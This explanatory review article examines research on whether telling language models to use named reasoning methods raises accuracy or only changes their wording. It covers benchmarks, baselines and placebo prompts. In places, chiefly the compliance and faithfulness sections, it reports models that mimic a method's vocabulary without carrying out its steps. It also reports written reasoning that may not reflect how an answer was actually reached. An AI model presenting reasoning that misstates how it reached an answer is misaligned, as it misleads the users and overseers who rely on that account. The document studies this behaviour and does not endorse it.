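# Does telling language models to use named human reasoning methods make them more accurate, or only change how their answers read?

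## What a named reasoning method is and what it could change

A named reasoning method is a thinking procedure that people have described and given a name. In differential diagnosis, doctors list the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms and rule them out one at a time. Project teams run premortems, in which they imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. Forecasters start from base rates, which are how often similar events have happened in the past. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take instructions in ordinary language, so anyone can name such a method in a request. People do this hoping for a more accurate answer, or at least one whose reasoning they can follow.

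Whether the hope is justified depends on whether the instruction changes the model's calculation or only the words around it. These two effects are hard to tell apart from the outside because a language model produces both its reasoning and its answer as text.

### How a prompt acts on a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as

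Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, M is the model and ⊕ joins the new token to the end. Nothing else carries over from one cycle to the next. Models do keep a cache of intermediate results to save time, but it holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the text.

Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add a single word. The person would write down partial results to use later. They might also do several sums in their head and write only the total, or use abbreviations an outsider would misread.

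A prompt can therefore affect the answer in two ways. It can affect it directly, because it stays in the text at every step. It also affects what the model writes before the answer, and that writing becomes input for everything after it. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) describes written reasoning as this kind of feedback, but notes that the text may contain errors and that later computation may not use it.

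Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) elicited it by putting a few solved examples, with the intermediate steps written out, in front of the question. The model then writes similar steps for the new problem. An instruction such as "let's think step by step", without examples, can have the same effect.

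Developers later trained this habit into the models. A reasoning model is trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, without being asked. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, gives the length of this reasoning as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Users of OpenAI's programming interface cannot see the raw reasoning, but they can request a summary. On some recent models, users cannot turn the reasoning off. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models on which thinking is always on, although they still answer easy queries directly. OpenAI offers no "none" setting for reasoning effort on GPT-6 Astra.

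A method's measured gain depends on the baseline, the prompt or condition it is compared with. An older model may write out steps only because the prompt asks it to use Bayes' theorem. A reasoning model usually writes steps on a hard problem anyway, so the method has to add something to reasoning that is already there. Wording can also change how much a model reasons. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that "Please think hard before responding." encourages Claude to think and "Answer directly without deliberating." suppresses thinking. Naming a method could well encourage more thinking by accident.

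### Four kinds of named method

Heuristics are the shortest kind of named method. Each is a rule of thumb about where to begin or what to weigh most. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) wrote a base-rate prompt around the question "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" and instructed the model to start from that figure and adjust it for the current case. The heuristic does not specify which events count as similar, and that choice can determine the answer.

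A decision framework fixes a sequence of stages, such as propose, evaluate, select. Schoenegger and colleagues' prompt for this framework begins "Generate 5 candidate answers to the question, providing reasoning for each", then covers the strengths and weaknesses of each candidate, and ends with a choice. The stages fit almost any subject, so they contain no subject-specific knowledge.

A debiasing checklist targets a known error of judgement. The standard instruction is to consider the opposite, which means looking for reasons why one's first answer might be wrong. A similar prompt from the forecasting set is "Imagine different scenarios where the event does or does not occur", after which the model has to work out how the scenarios affect its prediction. Some debiasing prompts identify an error but provide no step for removing it. For example, the same researchers wrote "Ensure that your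 prediction is not influenced by initial values or assumptions" to counter anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate.

A strategy library is a stored set of written procedures or lessons. The model is given the relevant ones or retrieves them itself. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) prepared such guidance for different types of problem in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. For a dilemma, the model first answers "which values are in conflict here?", then considers possible ways to resolve the conflict and what follows from each. Commercial tools have libraries too. OpenAI tells users of its coding agent Codex to type "$openai-docs migrate this project to gpt-5.5". The first word calls up a stored "skill" that applies the company's migration advice. Such an entry contains product facts as well as a procedure, so a better result might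 come from the facts.

These categories overlap. Schoenegger and colleagues class the premortem as a framework, and it does have stages, but people also use it to counter overconfidence. Prompts also differ in whether they explain the method. "Use Bayes' theorem" relies on whatever the model learned about the theorem in training. The longer Bayesian prompt in the forecasting set lists the steps: a starting probability, an update for each new piece of information and a final estimate. If the short prompt fails and the long one works, the model may have lacked the procedure, or may have had it but not connected it with the name.

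### One problem and four replies

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. *Effects of visualizing statistical information* (Binder, Krauss and Bruckmaier, 2015) illustrates it with a classic problem about breast cancer screening. Of the women screened, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The task is to work out how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

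The theorem divides the share of women who have cancer and test positive by the share of all women who test positive:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) = 0.008 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

Counting people gives the same result and is easier to follow. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. So 80 of the about 1,030 women who test positive have cancer. The tempting wrong answer is 80%, which is the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive. The question is how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer.

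Now suppose that someone gives a model this problem with the instruction "use Bayes' theorem". The table shows four invented replies.

| Reply | Is the answer right? | Does the text follow the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes out the 1% starting point, both products and the division, and ends on 7.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Sets up the same formula, writes 0.0095 where the false positives should be 0.095, and ends on 46% | No | Yes, with a slip |
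| States that "by Bayes' theorem, the updated probability is 80%" | No | No |
| Gives "about 7.8%" and nothing more | Yes | No |

Accuracy is whether the answer is right, and even judging that requires a rule for which answers to accept. Binder and colleagues accept anything from 7% to 8%. A reply that mistakenly does not multiply 9.6% by 99% gets 0.008 ÷ 0.104, or 7.7%, which still counts as correct.

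Compliance means that the written reasoning follows the method the user asked for, as judged by a person or another model. The reply that ends on 46% complies but is wrong, while the bare 7.8% is right without complying. The reply with 80% shows lexical mirroring, which means repeating a method's vocabulary without carrying out its steps. A judge who only looks for words such as "Bayes" and "updated" would pass that reply, but would fail one that reasoned from 80 women out of 1,030 without mentioning Bayes, even though that reasoning is Bayes' theorem in whole numbers. A compliance score is useful only if it is based on the steps carried out in the text.

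Compliance is harder to judge with reasoning models, because a bare "about 7.8%" may follow thousands of tokens of careful arithmetic that the user never sees. Asking to see that work does not always help, since Anthropic warns that several of its current models may decline to write out their reasoning.

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer, and a reader cannot establish it from any of the four replies. In the fully worked reply, the model may have reached 7.8% through the multiplications it wrote out, or it may have memorised the answer and added the steps without using them. The problem is famous, and the model may have been trained on text like the online tutorial *Bayes’ Theorem*, which opens with the same three percentages. The wrong reply may be entirely faithful. If the misplaced decimal point led to 46%, a reader can find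 the error and correct it.

Written steps can also be necessary to an answer and still explain it badly. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on the ones before it. The program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and needs every earlier number to get the next, but the list does not show the rule. A second program could add ten to each number as it writes and subtract ten as it reads. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would work just as well but mislead anyone who took it literally.

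### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Evidence that a method makes a model's answers more accurate is often weak evidence that it changes how the model reaches them, and vice versa.

The accuracy claim is a matter of counting. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and average over many questions. Boman defines the effect of an intervention as

Δ = average error without the intervention − average error with it

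and a method prompt is an intervention on the input. A positive Δ means fewer errors. Where the model picks its tokens partly at random, the averages need repeated samples or controlled random seeds. A positive Δ does not identify a unique cause, because a change at the start of the process alters everything downstream.

The claim about computation can be true even when Δ is zero or negative. Suppose a model reproduces a memorised answer of 7.8% when given no instruction about method. When told to use Bayes' theorem, it calculates the products, makes a mistake, and answers 46%. The computation has changed, but the answer is worse. Without the mistake, the model would have answered 7.8% again, and the benefit would appear only on a new problem with different percentages, where it could not rely on a memorised answer.

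Accuracy can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the method. Without an instruction to use Bayes' theorem, the model might answer "fairly unlikely", which a scorer who requires a number would mark wrong, whereas the instruction leads it to give a percentage. The instruction might also simply make the model write more before it answers. That would change the computation, but the gain in accuracy would come from the extra writing rather than from Bayes' theorem.

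Researchers have several tools for separating these possibilities. They can use a matched control, which is a prompt of the same length and layout with the method's content removed or replaced, to test whether a gain comes from the method or from the extra text. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activity to test whether some information, such as the 1% base rate, is present there. They can also use steering, which here means changing the model's internal activity while it runs, to test whether that activity affects the answer. Anthropic uses the same word to describe prompting.

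There are roughly three views of named methods. The first is that the method gives the model a better procedure than it would otherwise use. Li and colleagues support a version of this view, concluding that capable models have reasoning abilities they do not use on their own. The second is that any prompt to think at length would work as well. Anthropic leans towards this view, advising developers that "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a hand-written plan. The third and most sceptical is that the model adopts the method's vocabulary but reasons as before. Schoenegger and colleagues raise this possibility when they write of "superficial mimicry of Bayesian updating".

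## The view that a named method gives the model a better procedure

People who hold this view think that language models often fail at problems they have the skills to solve. A model may be able to split a problem into parts, pick out the relevant facts or check a result, but not do so when it would help. They think a named method helps by specifying which skills to use and in what order. The prompt does not have to teach the model anything new, just as a student who can factor a quadratic but does not notice that the problem calls for it may need only a hint.

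Evidence that models have unused skills comes largely from research on how developers make reasoning models. Developers usually take an existing model and train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) reviews findings that the existing model can often already produce the same lines of reasoning if researchers draw enough answers from it. If so, the extra training makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't create it, and a prompt might have some of the same effect. But a model that finds a good solution in one of many attempts won't necessarily find it on the first when given a description of a method, so researchers have to test that directly.

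### Letting the model pick its methods

No single method suits every problem, so someone has to choose. Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-DISCOVER*, left the choice to the model. They gave it a list of 39 short "reasoning modules", among them "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?" and the familiar "Let's think step by step". The model also saw a few problems from the task at hand, without their answers. It then wrote a plan in three steps:

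- **Select:** the model picks the modules that look useful for the task.
- **Adapt:** it rewrites them to fit. For arithmetic, "break the problem into subproblems" might become "calculate each arithmetic operation in order".
- **Implement:** it turns the rewritten modules into a plan in JSON, a data format made of labelled fields. A plan that a person wrote for some other task serves as a pattern.

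Each step is one call to the same model M, and its output becomes part of the next input:

D_S = M(p_S ∥ D ∥ t)

D_A = M(p_A ∥ D_S ∥ t)

D_I = M(p_I ∥ H ∥ D_A ∥ t)

Here D is the list of modules, t the example problems, H the human-written plan, and each p the instruction for that step. The sign ∥ joins pieces of text. The result, D_I, is the plan, which the model writes once per task. For each problem, the model then fills in the plan's fields in order, ending with the answer. The instruction for this stage includes the sentence "Do not simply rephrase the keys", which is meant to keep the model from just repeating the plan's wording.

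Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the model had to name the shape drawn by a list of commands. With chain of thought, the model wrote early on that the lines did not form a regular shape, and it answered "kite". The Self-Discover plan had a field for the start and end of each line and another for whether the path closed. When the model filled these in, it recorded that the last line returned to the first point, counted seven corners and correctly answered "heptagon".

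They compared the method with other prompts on three benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). BIG-Bench Hard has 23 varied reasoning tasks. In Thinking for Doing, the model reads a story and has to infer what the characters believe in order to choose an action. MATH consists of competition math problems. GPT-4 scored as follows.

| Prompt | BIG-Bench Hard | Thinking for Doing | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
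| Answer directly | 58% | 51% | 70.5% |
| Chain of thought | 75% | 52% | 71% |
| Make a plan, then solve | 73% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-Discover | 81% | 85% | 73% |

Zhou and colleagues claim a gain of up to 32% over chain of thought. That figure is in percentage points and comes only from Thinking for Doing, where the gap in the table is 33 points over chain of thought and 32 over the best alternative. On MATH, the gain over chain of thought was 2 points.

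The 6-point gain on BIG-Bench Hard is also uneven. GPT-4 did better with Self-Discover than with chain of thought on 14 of the 23 tasks, equally well on 3 and worse on 6. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 90% on judging whether statements about sport are plausible, but fell from 92% to 70% on multi-step arithmetic and from 80% to 68% on tracking seven objects as people swap them. These results partly fit the view. A question about sport may require knowledge that the model does not use unless prompted. A long sum leaves little choice of method, so a general plan may only hinder the model.

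An analysis of errors on MATH supports the same conclusion. Google's PaLM 2-L wrote a plan for each of 200 problems, and Zhou and colleagues judged that a person could solve the problem by following the plan in 175 cases. The model still got 99 answers wrong, and about three-quarters of those errors were slips in carrying out the plan. A better procedure had limited value for a model that could not reliably do the arithmetic. Some of the bad plans were nearly right. One plan, for counting the numbers that are multiples of 3 or 4 but not of 12, added the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 4 and subtracted the number of multiples of 12 once, although the sum counts them twice.

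Plans could also help a model that had not written them. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote poor plans itself, but with plans from GPT-4 it reached 52% on a task about ambiguous sentences, versus 42% with chain of thought. This supports the idea that a good procedure is useful. It is weaker support for the idea that the model already had the procedure, because GPT-4 wrote the plans.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that Self-Discover needs 10 to 40 times less computation than two other methods, neither of which is ordinary chain of thought. One, self-consistency, has the model answer the same question ten times and takes the most common answer. The other applies every module separately and takes a vote, which needs about 40 calls. Self-Discover needs one call per problem and three more for the task as a whole. The comparison covers two tasks and counts calls, not tokens. Zhou and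 colleagues acknowledge that their method uses longer inputs and outputs than chain of thought, and therefore costs more.

### The same plan in prose

The original method had models write the plan in JSON, partly because Zhou and colleagues expected this to improve reasoning. Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025) tested this in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* by having models write the plan either as JSON or as ordinary prose. Both versions used the same modules and the same select and adapt steps. The models also wrote a new plan for every problem.

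The models scored higher with prose plans than with JSON plans in every comparison. On 200 MATH problems, Llama 3.1 405B scored 63.5% with JSON plans and 75.5% with prose plans, a 12-point gain that Gunasekara and Ratnayake report as a relative gain of 18.9%. Mistral Large scored 67.5% with JSON plans and 76.5% with prose plans. On BIG-Bench Hard, the advantage was only about 2 points for each model.

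The format of a method can matter more than many of the gains that researchers attribute to methods. Self-Discover improved GPT-4's score on MATH by 2 points over chain of thought, while the change of format here added 9 to 12. This does not refute the view, since a clumsy format may have hidden some of the benefit of a good plan, but it does mean that results from one format may not hold for the method in general. Gunasekara and Ratnayake also did not test plain chain of thought. They relied on the earlier finding that Self-Discover beats it, so their results cannot confirm that either version still does on newer models.

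Gunasekara and Ratnayake's most favourable result for the view is on Thinking for Doing, which they rebuilt from public data because the original is not available. Llama answered every problem correctly when it used one JSON plan for the whole task. It scored 73.2% when it wrote a new JSON plan for each problem, and 78.9% with new prose plans. The stories all have a similar form, so one good plan fits them all, while writing a new plan for each problem gives the model more chances to make a mistake. But the model that wrote the single plan had also seen ten example problems. With five examples, Llama's score with separate prose plans rose to 86.4%, so some of the difference came from knowing what the task looked like. Gunasekara and Ratnayake did not test using one prose plan for the whole task.

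### From one long prompt to separate calls

Self-Discover draws its modules from a mixed bag of problem-solving advice. Another line of work starts from cognitive psychology, and in particular from the theory that people reason by combining a small number of basic mental operations. Kramer and Baumann (2024), in *Unlocking Structured Thinking in Language Models with Cognitive Prompting*, put eight such operations into a prompt: goal clarification, decomposition, filtering, reorganization, pattern recognition, abstraction, generalization and integration. They describe the ideal prompt as the sequence of operations S* that maximises performance f:

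S* = arg max f(S)

In practice they did not solve this problem. They settled on a fixed order after preliminary experiments, and in a second version they let the model choose the next operation at each step. A third version added summaries of solutions the model had already got right.

They tested six models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and reported that cognitive prompting consistently beat a plain request for an answer. The best result was 95%, from Llama 3.1 70B with worked solutions added to the prompt. Worked examples can help a model whether or not it follows a psychological theory, so it is hard to attribute this score to the operations. When Llama could choose which operations to use, it mostly used short sequences. The most frequent sequence had only three of the eight operations: goal clarification, decomposition and pattern recognition.

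The psychological names also make the instructions sound more sophisticated than they are. In the version for arithmetic, "pattern recognition" means "define each variable clearly", and "generalization" means "Solve the equations step by step". These are ordinary instructions for doing algebra. If they help, a teacher's description of how to solve word problems might help as much. Javadov and colleagues make a similar complaint about this research, calling its components "task-decomposition heuristics with cognitively flavored names".

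Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025), in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, raised a different objection to cognitive prompting, that the operations can interfere with one another because they are all in one long text. They instead run each operation as a separate call to the same model. The model works on a problem until it calls one of four "tools". The system then pauses, sends the problem to a fresh copy of the model with instructions for that one operation, and returns the result to the main text.

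The "understand question" tool identifies the concepts and useful theorems in a problem. "Recall related" produces two or three similar problems with solutions. "Examine answer" checks the work so far for mistakes, and "backtracking" finds the last sound step and proposes another way forward from there. The instructions for three of the four tools forbid solving the problem or giving its answer. The main model chooses which tools to use and when.

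Their most striking result is for GPT-4.1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for high-school students. The model scored 26.7% alone and 43.3% with the tools, close to the 44.6% of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. But the exam has only 30 problems, so the gain is five more correct answers, and a score of around 40% has a standard error of about 9 points. Llama 3.3 70B was tested on more problems. With the tools, its score rose from 57.0% to 74.7% on 500 MATH problems and from 33.0% to 51.0% on 83 problems from other competitions.

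Ebouky and colleagues also compared their tools with cognitive prompting on 50 mathematics problems.

| Model | Baseline | Cognitive prompting | Cognitive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.8% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9% | 47.1% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.8% | 66.0% | 80.0% |

Cognitive prompting made the two smallest models slightly worse, while the tools helped all four models. On its face, this is good evidence that a method works better when the model carries out each step separately.

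### What came with the tools

The baseline model received only the words "Solve the math problem:" and the question. The model with tools received a page of instructions that covered much more than the four operations. Ebouky and colleagues told it that it was an expert, that it should not give up or answer without reasoning, and that it would receive $1,000,000 for a correct solution. They also let it write and run Python code. The prompt for cognitive prompting included neither code nor a reward.

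Their own worked example shows why the code matters. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for the largest number that divides 3339, 2961 and 1491. Without tools, the model chose Euclid's algorithm, a standard and suitable method, but in the second division it wrote a remainder of 375 instead of 315, and it ended on 3 rather than 21. With tools, it first called "understand question", which recommended splitting each number into its prime factors. The model called the code tool instead, and Python's built-in function returned 21. "Examine answer" then approved the result.

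The baseline had a good procedure but made an arithmetic error, as PaLM 2-L often did when following its Self-Discover plans. Doing the calculation in code fixed the error. One example cannot show how often this happened. A fair test would give the baseline the same access to code, but Ebouky and colleagues do not report one.

The results for single tools raise a related doubt. Llama 3.3 70B went from 52.8% to 79.5% with only "understand question". It also reached 78.2% with only "backtracking", 75.1% with "recall related" and 74.9% with "examine answer". Analysing a question before starting is very different from repairing a failed attempt, so if the choice of operation were what mattered, the gains would probably differ more. The similar gains from all four tools suggest that much of the improvement came from something they shared, such as the code, the general instructions or the extra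 reasoning.

Code cannot explain the whole gain, because cognitive prompting without code still raised the same Llama model's score from 52.8% to 66.0%, about half of the full improvement. That half could come from the eight operations or from the request for "detailed reasoning and calculations", and separating the two depends on the choice of baseline.

Javadov and colleagues controlled for more of this in NeuReasoner, their successor to cognitive tools. One model plays all the roles. At each step, it picks one of four "neuro lenses", which are instructions modelled on brain networks for language, logic, social understanding and imagining situations. It also picks one of six "cognitive lenses", for operations such as breaking up the question, proposing an answer and checking it. These are based on a theory that treats reasoning as the attempt to settle a question. The two lenses run as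 separate calls, neither of which receives the other's output, and the main model combines the results. The model repeats this until it commits to an answer or runs out of steps.

They applied this to Qwen3 models, which developers trained to have a "thinking" mode that can be switched on or off. With thinking off, the larger models matched or beat their own thinking mode on arithmetic, code, Bayesian reasoning and learning from rewards. The gains did not come merely from calling the model more often, because they held up against two alternatives that used the same number of calls, one that took a vote among repeated answers and one that repeatedly revised a single answer. The Bayesian and reward-learning results are the cleaner evidence, since the mathematics and coding tests again used a version with access to tools.

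One of the Bayesian problems shows what a better procedure can look like. The model has to estimate which of two urns a ball came from. It is given the starting probability of each urn and the ball's colour, which is blue. Blue balls are equally common in both urns, so the colour provides no information about which urn the ball came from. A model that only imitated Bayesian updating might still change its estimate in response to the new evidence. Qwen3 14B with NeuReasoner kept the starting probability, which is correct.

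The method did worse than the trained thinking mode on two tasks where the model had to act under uncertainty. In one, the model decided whether to keep inflating a balloon for a larger reward at the risk of bursting it. In the other, it chose repeatedly between slot machines whose payouts drifted over time. Javadov and colleagues conclude that prompting can recover some kinds of reasoning but not others. This limits the view that named methods bring out hidden skills, because forecasting and planning involve many decisions under uncertainty.

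### Orderings taken from successful reasoning

Li and colleagues tried to find out which orderings of 28 "cognitive elements" go with correct answers, whereas all the methods so far began with someone's idea of how good reasoning should go. They drew the elements from research on human thought. Some are properties of sound reasoning, such as logical coherence. Others are ways to monitor one's own thinking, ways to organise knowledge, or operations such as verification and working backwards from a goal.

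The researchers collected 192,212 pieces of written reasoning from 18 models. Most came from 16 text models that each worked on 10,597 problems, and the rest involved audio or images. GPT-4.1 marked where each element appeared in each text and whether it was fully or partly present. The researchers then turned these marks into a graph whose links show when one element follows, contains or happens alongside another.

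From the graphs they derived two routes for each type of problem. The typical route starts with the element that most often comes first and follows the most frequent links. The successful route follows the links most strongly associated with correct answers. They measured the association with normalised pointwise mutual information, which for a feature x is

NPMI = log[P(x, correct) ÷ (P(x) × P(correct))] ÷ −log P(x, correct)

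It is zero if x appears in correct reasoning exactly as often as chance would predict, and positive if it appears more often.

The routes differed mainly at the beginning. Models tended to start by drawing inferences from the given facts, which was the first element in 36% of the texts on problems with a set procedure and 45% of those on diagnosing and solving a practical problem. The successful routes for both types began by identifying the relevant features of the problem. The hidden-skills view predicts this sort of pattern, in which models have the right operation but do not start with it. However, this is only a correlation, and an easy problem might make it simpler both to identify what matters and to get the right answer.

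Li and colleagues then tested whether the successful routes could guide a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each route into instructions, from 344 words for story problems to 1,215 for dilemmas. Besides the questions about conflicting values and possible resolutions, the dilemma prompt includes instructions to check the important details and the consistency of the conclusion. Fifteen open models attempted 50 problems of each of 11 types, with and without the guidance. Half of each model's problems were ones it had originally got right, so the researchers could see whether guidance did harm.

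The table shows the average change in percentage points. Li and colleagues grouped the models by their accuracy without guidance. Well-structured problems have clear goals and known procedures, unlike ill-structured ones such as dilemmas.

| Models | All types | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas only | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 | −4.0 |
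| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 | −6.0 |
| Least accurate five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 | −7.2 |

The top group rose from 59.0% to 64.3% overall. These models already write long reasoning without being asked, so the guidance did more than make them show their work. Li and colleagues suggest that weaker models do badly because they cannot handle the demands of following a plan with several phases while also solving the problem. This fits a sensible version of the view, in which a method helps only a model that can carry it out. But the averages hide large differences. Hermes 3 8B, in the weakest group, gained 21.3 points on ill-structured problems and lost 22.7 on well-structured ones.

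The big gain on dilemmas calls for some caution because of how the researchers scored it. GPT-4.1 judged each reply against a reference answer. Dilemmas have no answer key, and their reference answers came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the guidance. A reply that follows Claude's guidance may score better because it resembles Claude's answer. This is less of a concern for the smaller gain on well-structured problems, because many of them have right or wrong answers.

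The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the ordering, because the unguided models got only the problem. A direct test would give models the same elements in a different order, or general advice of the same length from Claude. The "most accurate" group contains only open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The guidance test did not include DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest text model in the study and the most accurate at 84.0%, so it is still an open question whether much stronger models also have unused skills.

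### Failed reasoning that stays coherent

Li and colleagues also compared models with people. They recorded 1,346 spoken solutions by 236 participants to 30 everyday problems, and had 15 of the models solve the same problems. Both people and models selected relevant facts, broke down the problem and made step-by-step inferences more in correct solutions than in incorrect ones.

People and models differed in how they failed. On a scale from 0 to 2, adjusted for length, the logical coherence of people's reasoning averaged 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong. For models the difference was 0.18, less than a quarter as large. People who were failing also talked more about their own limits, as in "I am not good at this type of problems." The comparison is imperfect because people leave things out when they think aloud, while models write in full sentences. But someone who judged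 the models' solutions by their coherence would have missed most of the failures.

Many named methods ask for orderly stages, but a model can produce orderly text whether or not its reasoning works. Verification of individual steps was a better sign of a correct solution than orderliness, scoring 0.79 in the models' correct solutions and 0.21 in their incorrect ones.

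## The view that any instruction to think at length would do as well

Most of the methods described so far, including Self-Discover and cognitive tools, also make a model write more before it answers. Sceptics argue that the extra writing could explain the gains by itself. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A prompt that names a method leads the model to write longer reasoning.
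2. Longer reasoning makes answers more accurate on many tasks.
3. Many studies compare the method with a prompt that gets a short answer.
4. So the gains in those studies could come entirely from the longer reasoning, and the method's own content may add nothing.

A premortem might help, but a study that compares it only with short answers cannot show that it helps more than "think step by step" would. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for medical second opinions from language models, makes the same point about structured prompts. If they use more tokens, more calls or extra rounds of critique, the structure may not be the cause of a higher score.

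In Zhou and colleagues' tests on BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-4 scored 23 points higher with Self-Discover than when it answered directly, but only 6 points higher than with chain of thought.

### Requested and forced answers

To measure what written reasoning adds, researchers compare a model's answers with and without it. To get answers without it, they usually ask for only the final answer, but the model may write out its reasoning anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that only four constrained the direct answer.

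The researchers compared the usual kind of direct answer, which they call the requested baseline, with a forced baseline that leaves the model no room to reason. For a forced answer, they began the reply themselves by opening the box that holds the final answer, then cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens.

In one of their problems, the task is to find what number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. The answer is 3/2. When forced to answer immediately, one model incorrectly wrote 10 × 3/2. When told to give only the final answer, the same model started explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, in an 84-token reply.

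Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they measured the share of requested answers that ran past 16 tokens. The average share was 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500 (a set of competition problems), and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. Even when the prompt included "Do not show any working under any circumstances", models wrote long answers a third of the time.

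A long answer does not always contain reasoning, since it may just restate the question. Another language model checked a sample of 2,525 answers for steps towards the solution and found them in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, but in at most 1% of the short ones. The long answers were also more accurate. On MATH-500, 38.0% of them were right, while the same models got 17.7% of the same questions right when forced and 46.9% with chain of thought.

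Some models reason without being asked much more than others, so the baseline affects which models seem to benefit from chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more under each baseline. Switching the baseline reversed the order for roughly a fifth of the pairs on each test set, from 18% on BIG-Bench Hard to 21% on MATH-500. Rewording the sentence that asked for the final answer also reversed the order for 13% of pairs on GSM8K under the requested baseline, but only 1% under the forced baseline.

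The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. When asked for only the final answer, it still gave long answers to 79% of the 398 MATH-500 problems. Chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over this requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced one.

A short calculation shows how much of the difference those long answers explain. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain of thought and F its accuracy when forced. If long requested answers are as good as chain of thought and short ones are as good as forced answers, then

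requested accuracy ≈ w × C + (1 − w) × F

and the gain from chain of thought over the requested baseline is

C − requested accuracy ≈ (1 − w) × (C − F)

For Qwen4-Max this gives 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7.

The correction is only approximate. On MATH-500, models were less accurate when asked for long answers than when using chain of thought, and they wrote more on harder questions, where the gain may differ. The correction still reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs on MATH-500 from 84 to 24, out of 406. On GSM8K the number fell only from 83 to 48. The correction did not help on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many of its answers are long names, so a long reply is a poor sign of reasoning.

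Ariel and colleagues did not test named methods, but their results show how easily a study could overstate the value of one. Suppose a Bayesian prompt helped Qwen4-Max on these problems exactly as much as "Let's think step by step" did. A researcher would then report a gain of 16.0 points over forced direct answers, 2.7 points over requested direct answers, and none over chain of thought. Only the comparison with chain of thought tests whether Bayes' theorem adds anything.

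The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of an effect. On GSM8K, showing the models five questions with their answers but no working lowered accuracy by 5.67 points under the requested baseline and raised it by 2.87 under the forced one. The examples had nearly stopped the models from reasoning unasked, cutting w from 43.7% to 4.0%. A method prompt that demands a compact answer format might also suppress this reasoning, and a researcher could then wrongly blame the method for the lower accuracy.

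### Placebo prompts

A matched control tests this more directly, because it acts as a placebo for the method. Early experiments used such controls for the worked examples in chain-of-thought prompts. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, rewrote the examples for BIG-Bench Hard so that the reasoning made no sense but still ended on the right answer. One example drops a "not" from a logical expression "Because English does not permit multiple negatives". In another, today's date is given as 11/12/2018 because tomorrow's is 11/12/2019.

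They tested these prompts on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. On average, the nonsensical examples helped almost as much as the valid ones, and both beat asking for the answer alone. They also found that three of the original "valid" prompts, which other researchers had written by hand, already contained mistakes, such as giving 123 as the product of −61 and −3.

The examples' coherence still matters. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) also found that invalid reasoning in the examples lowered scores only slightly, to about 39 to 44 on several measures, while incoherent wording lowered them to between 24 and 35. The reasoning that models wrote after seeing invalid examples looked much like ordinary chain of thought. The models seem to have followed the examples in writing out relevant steps in a sensible order, but to have supplied the logic themselves.

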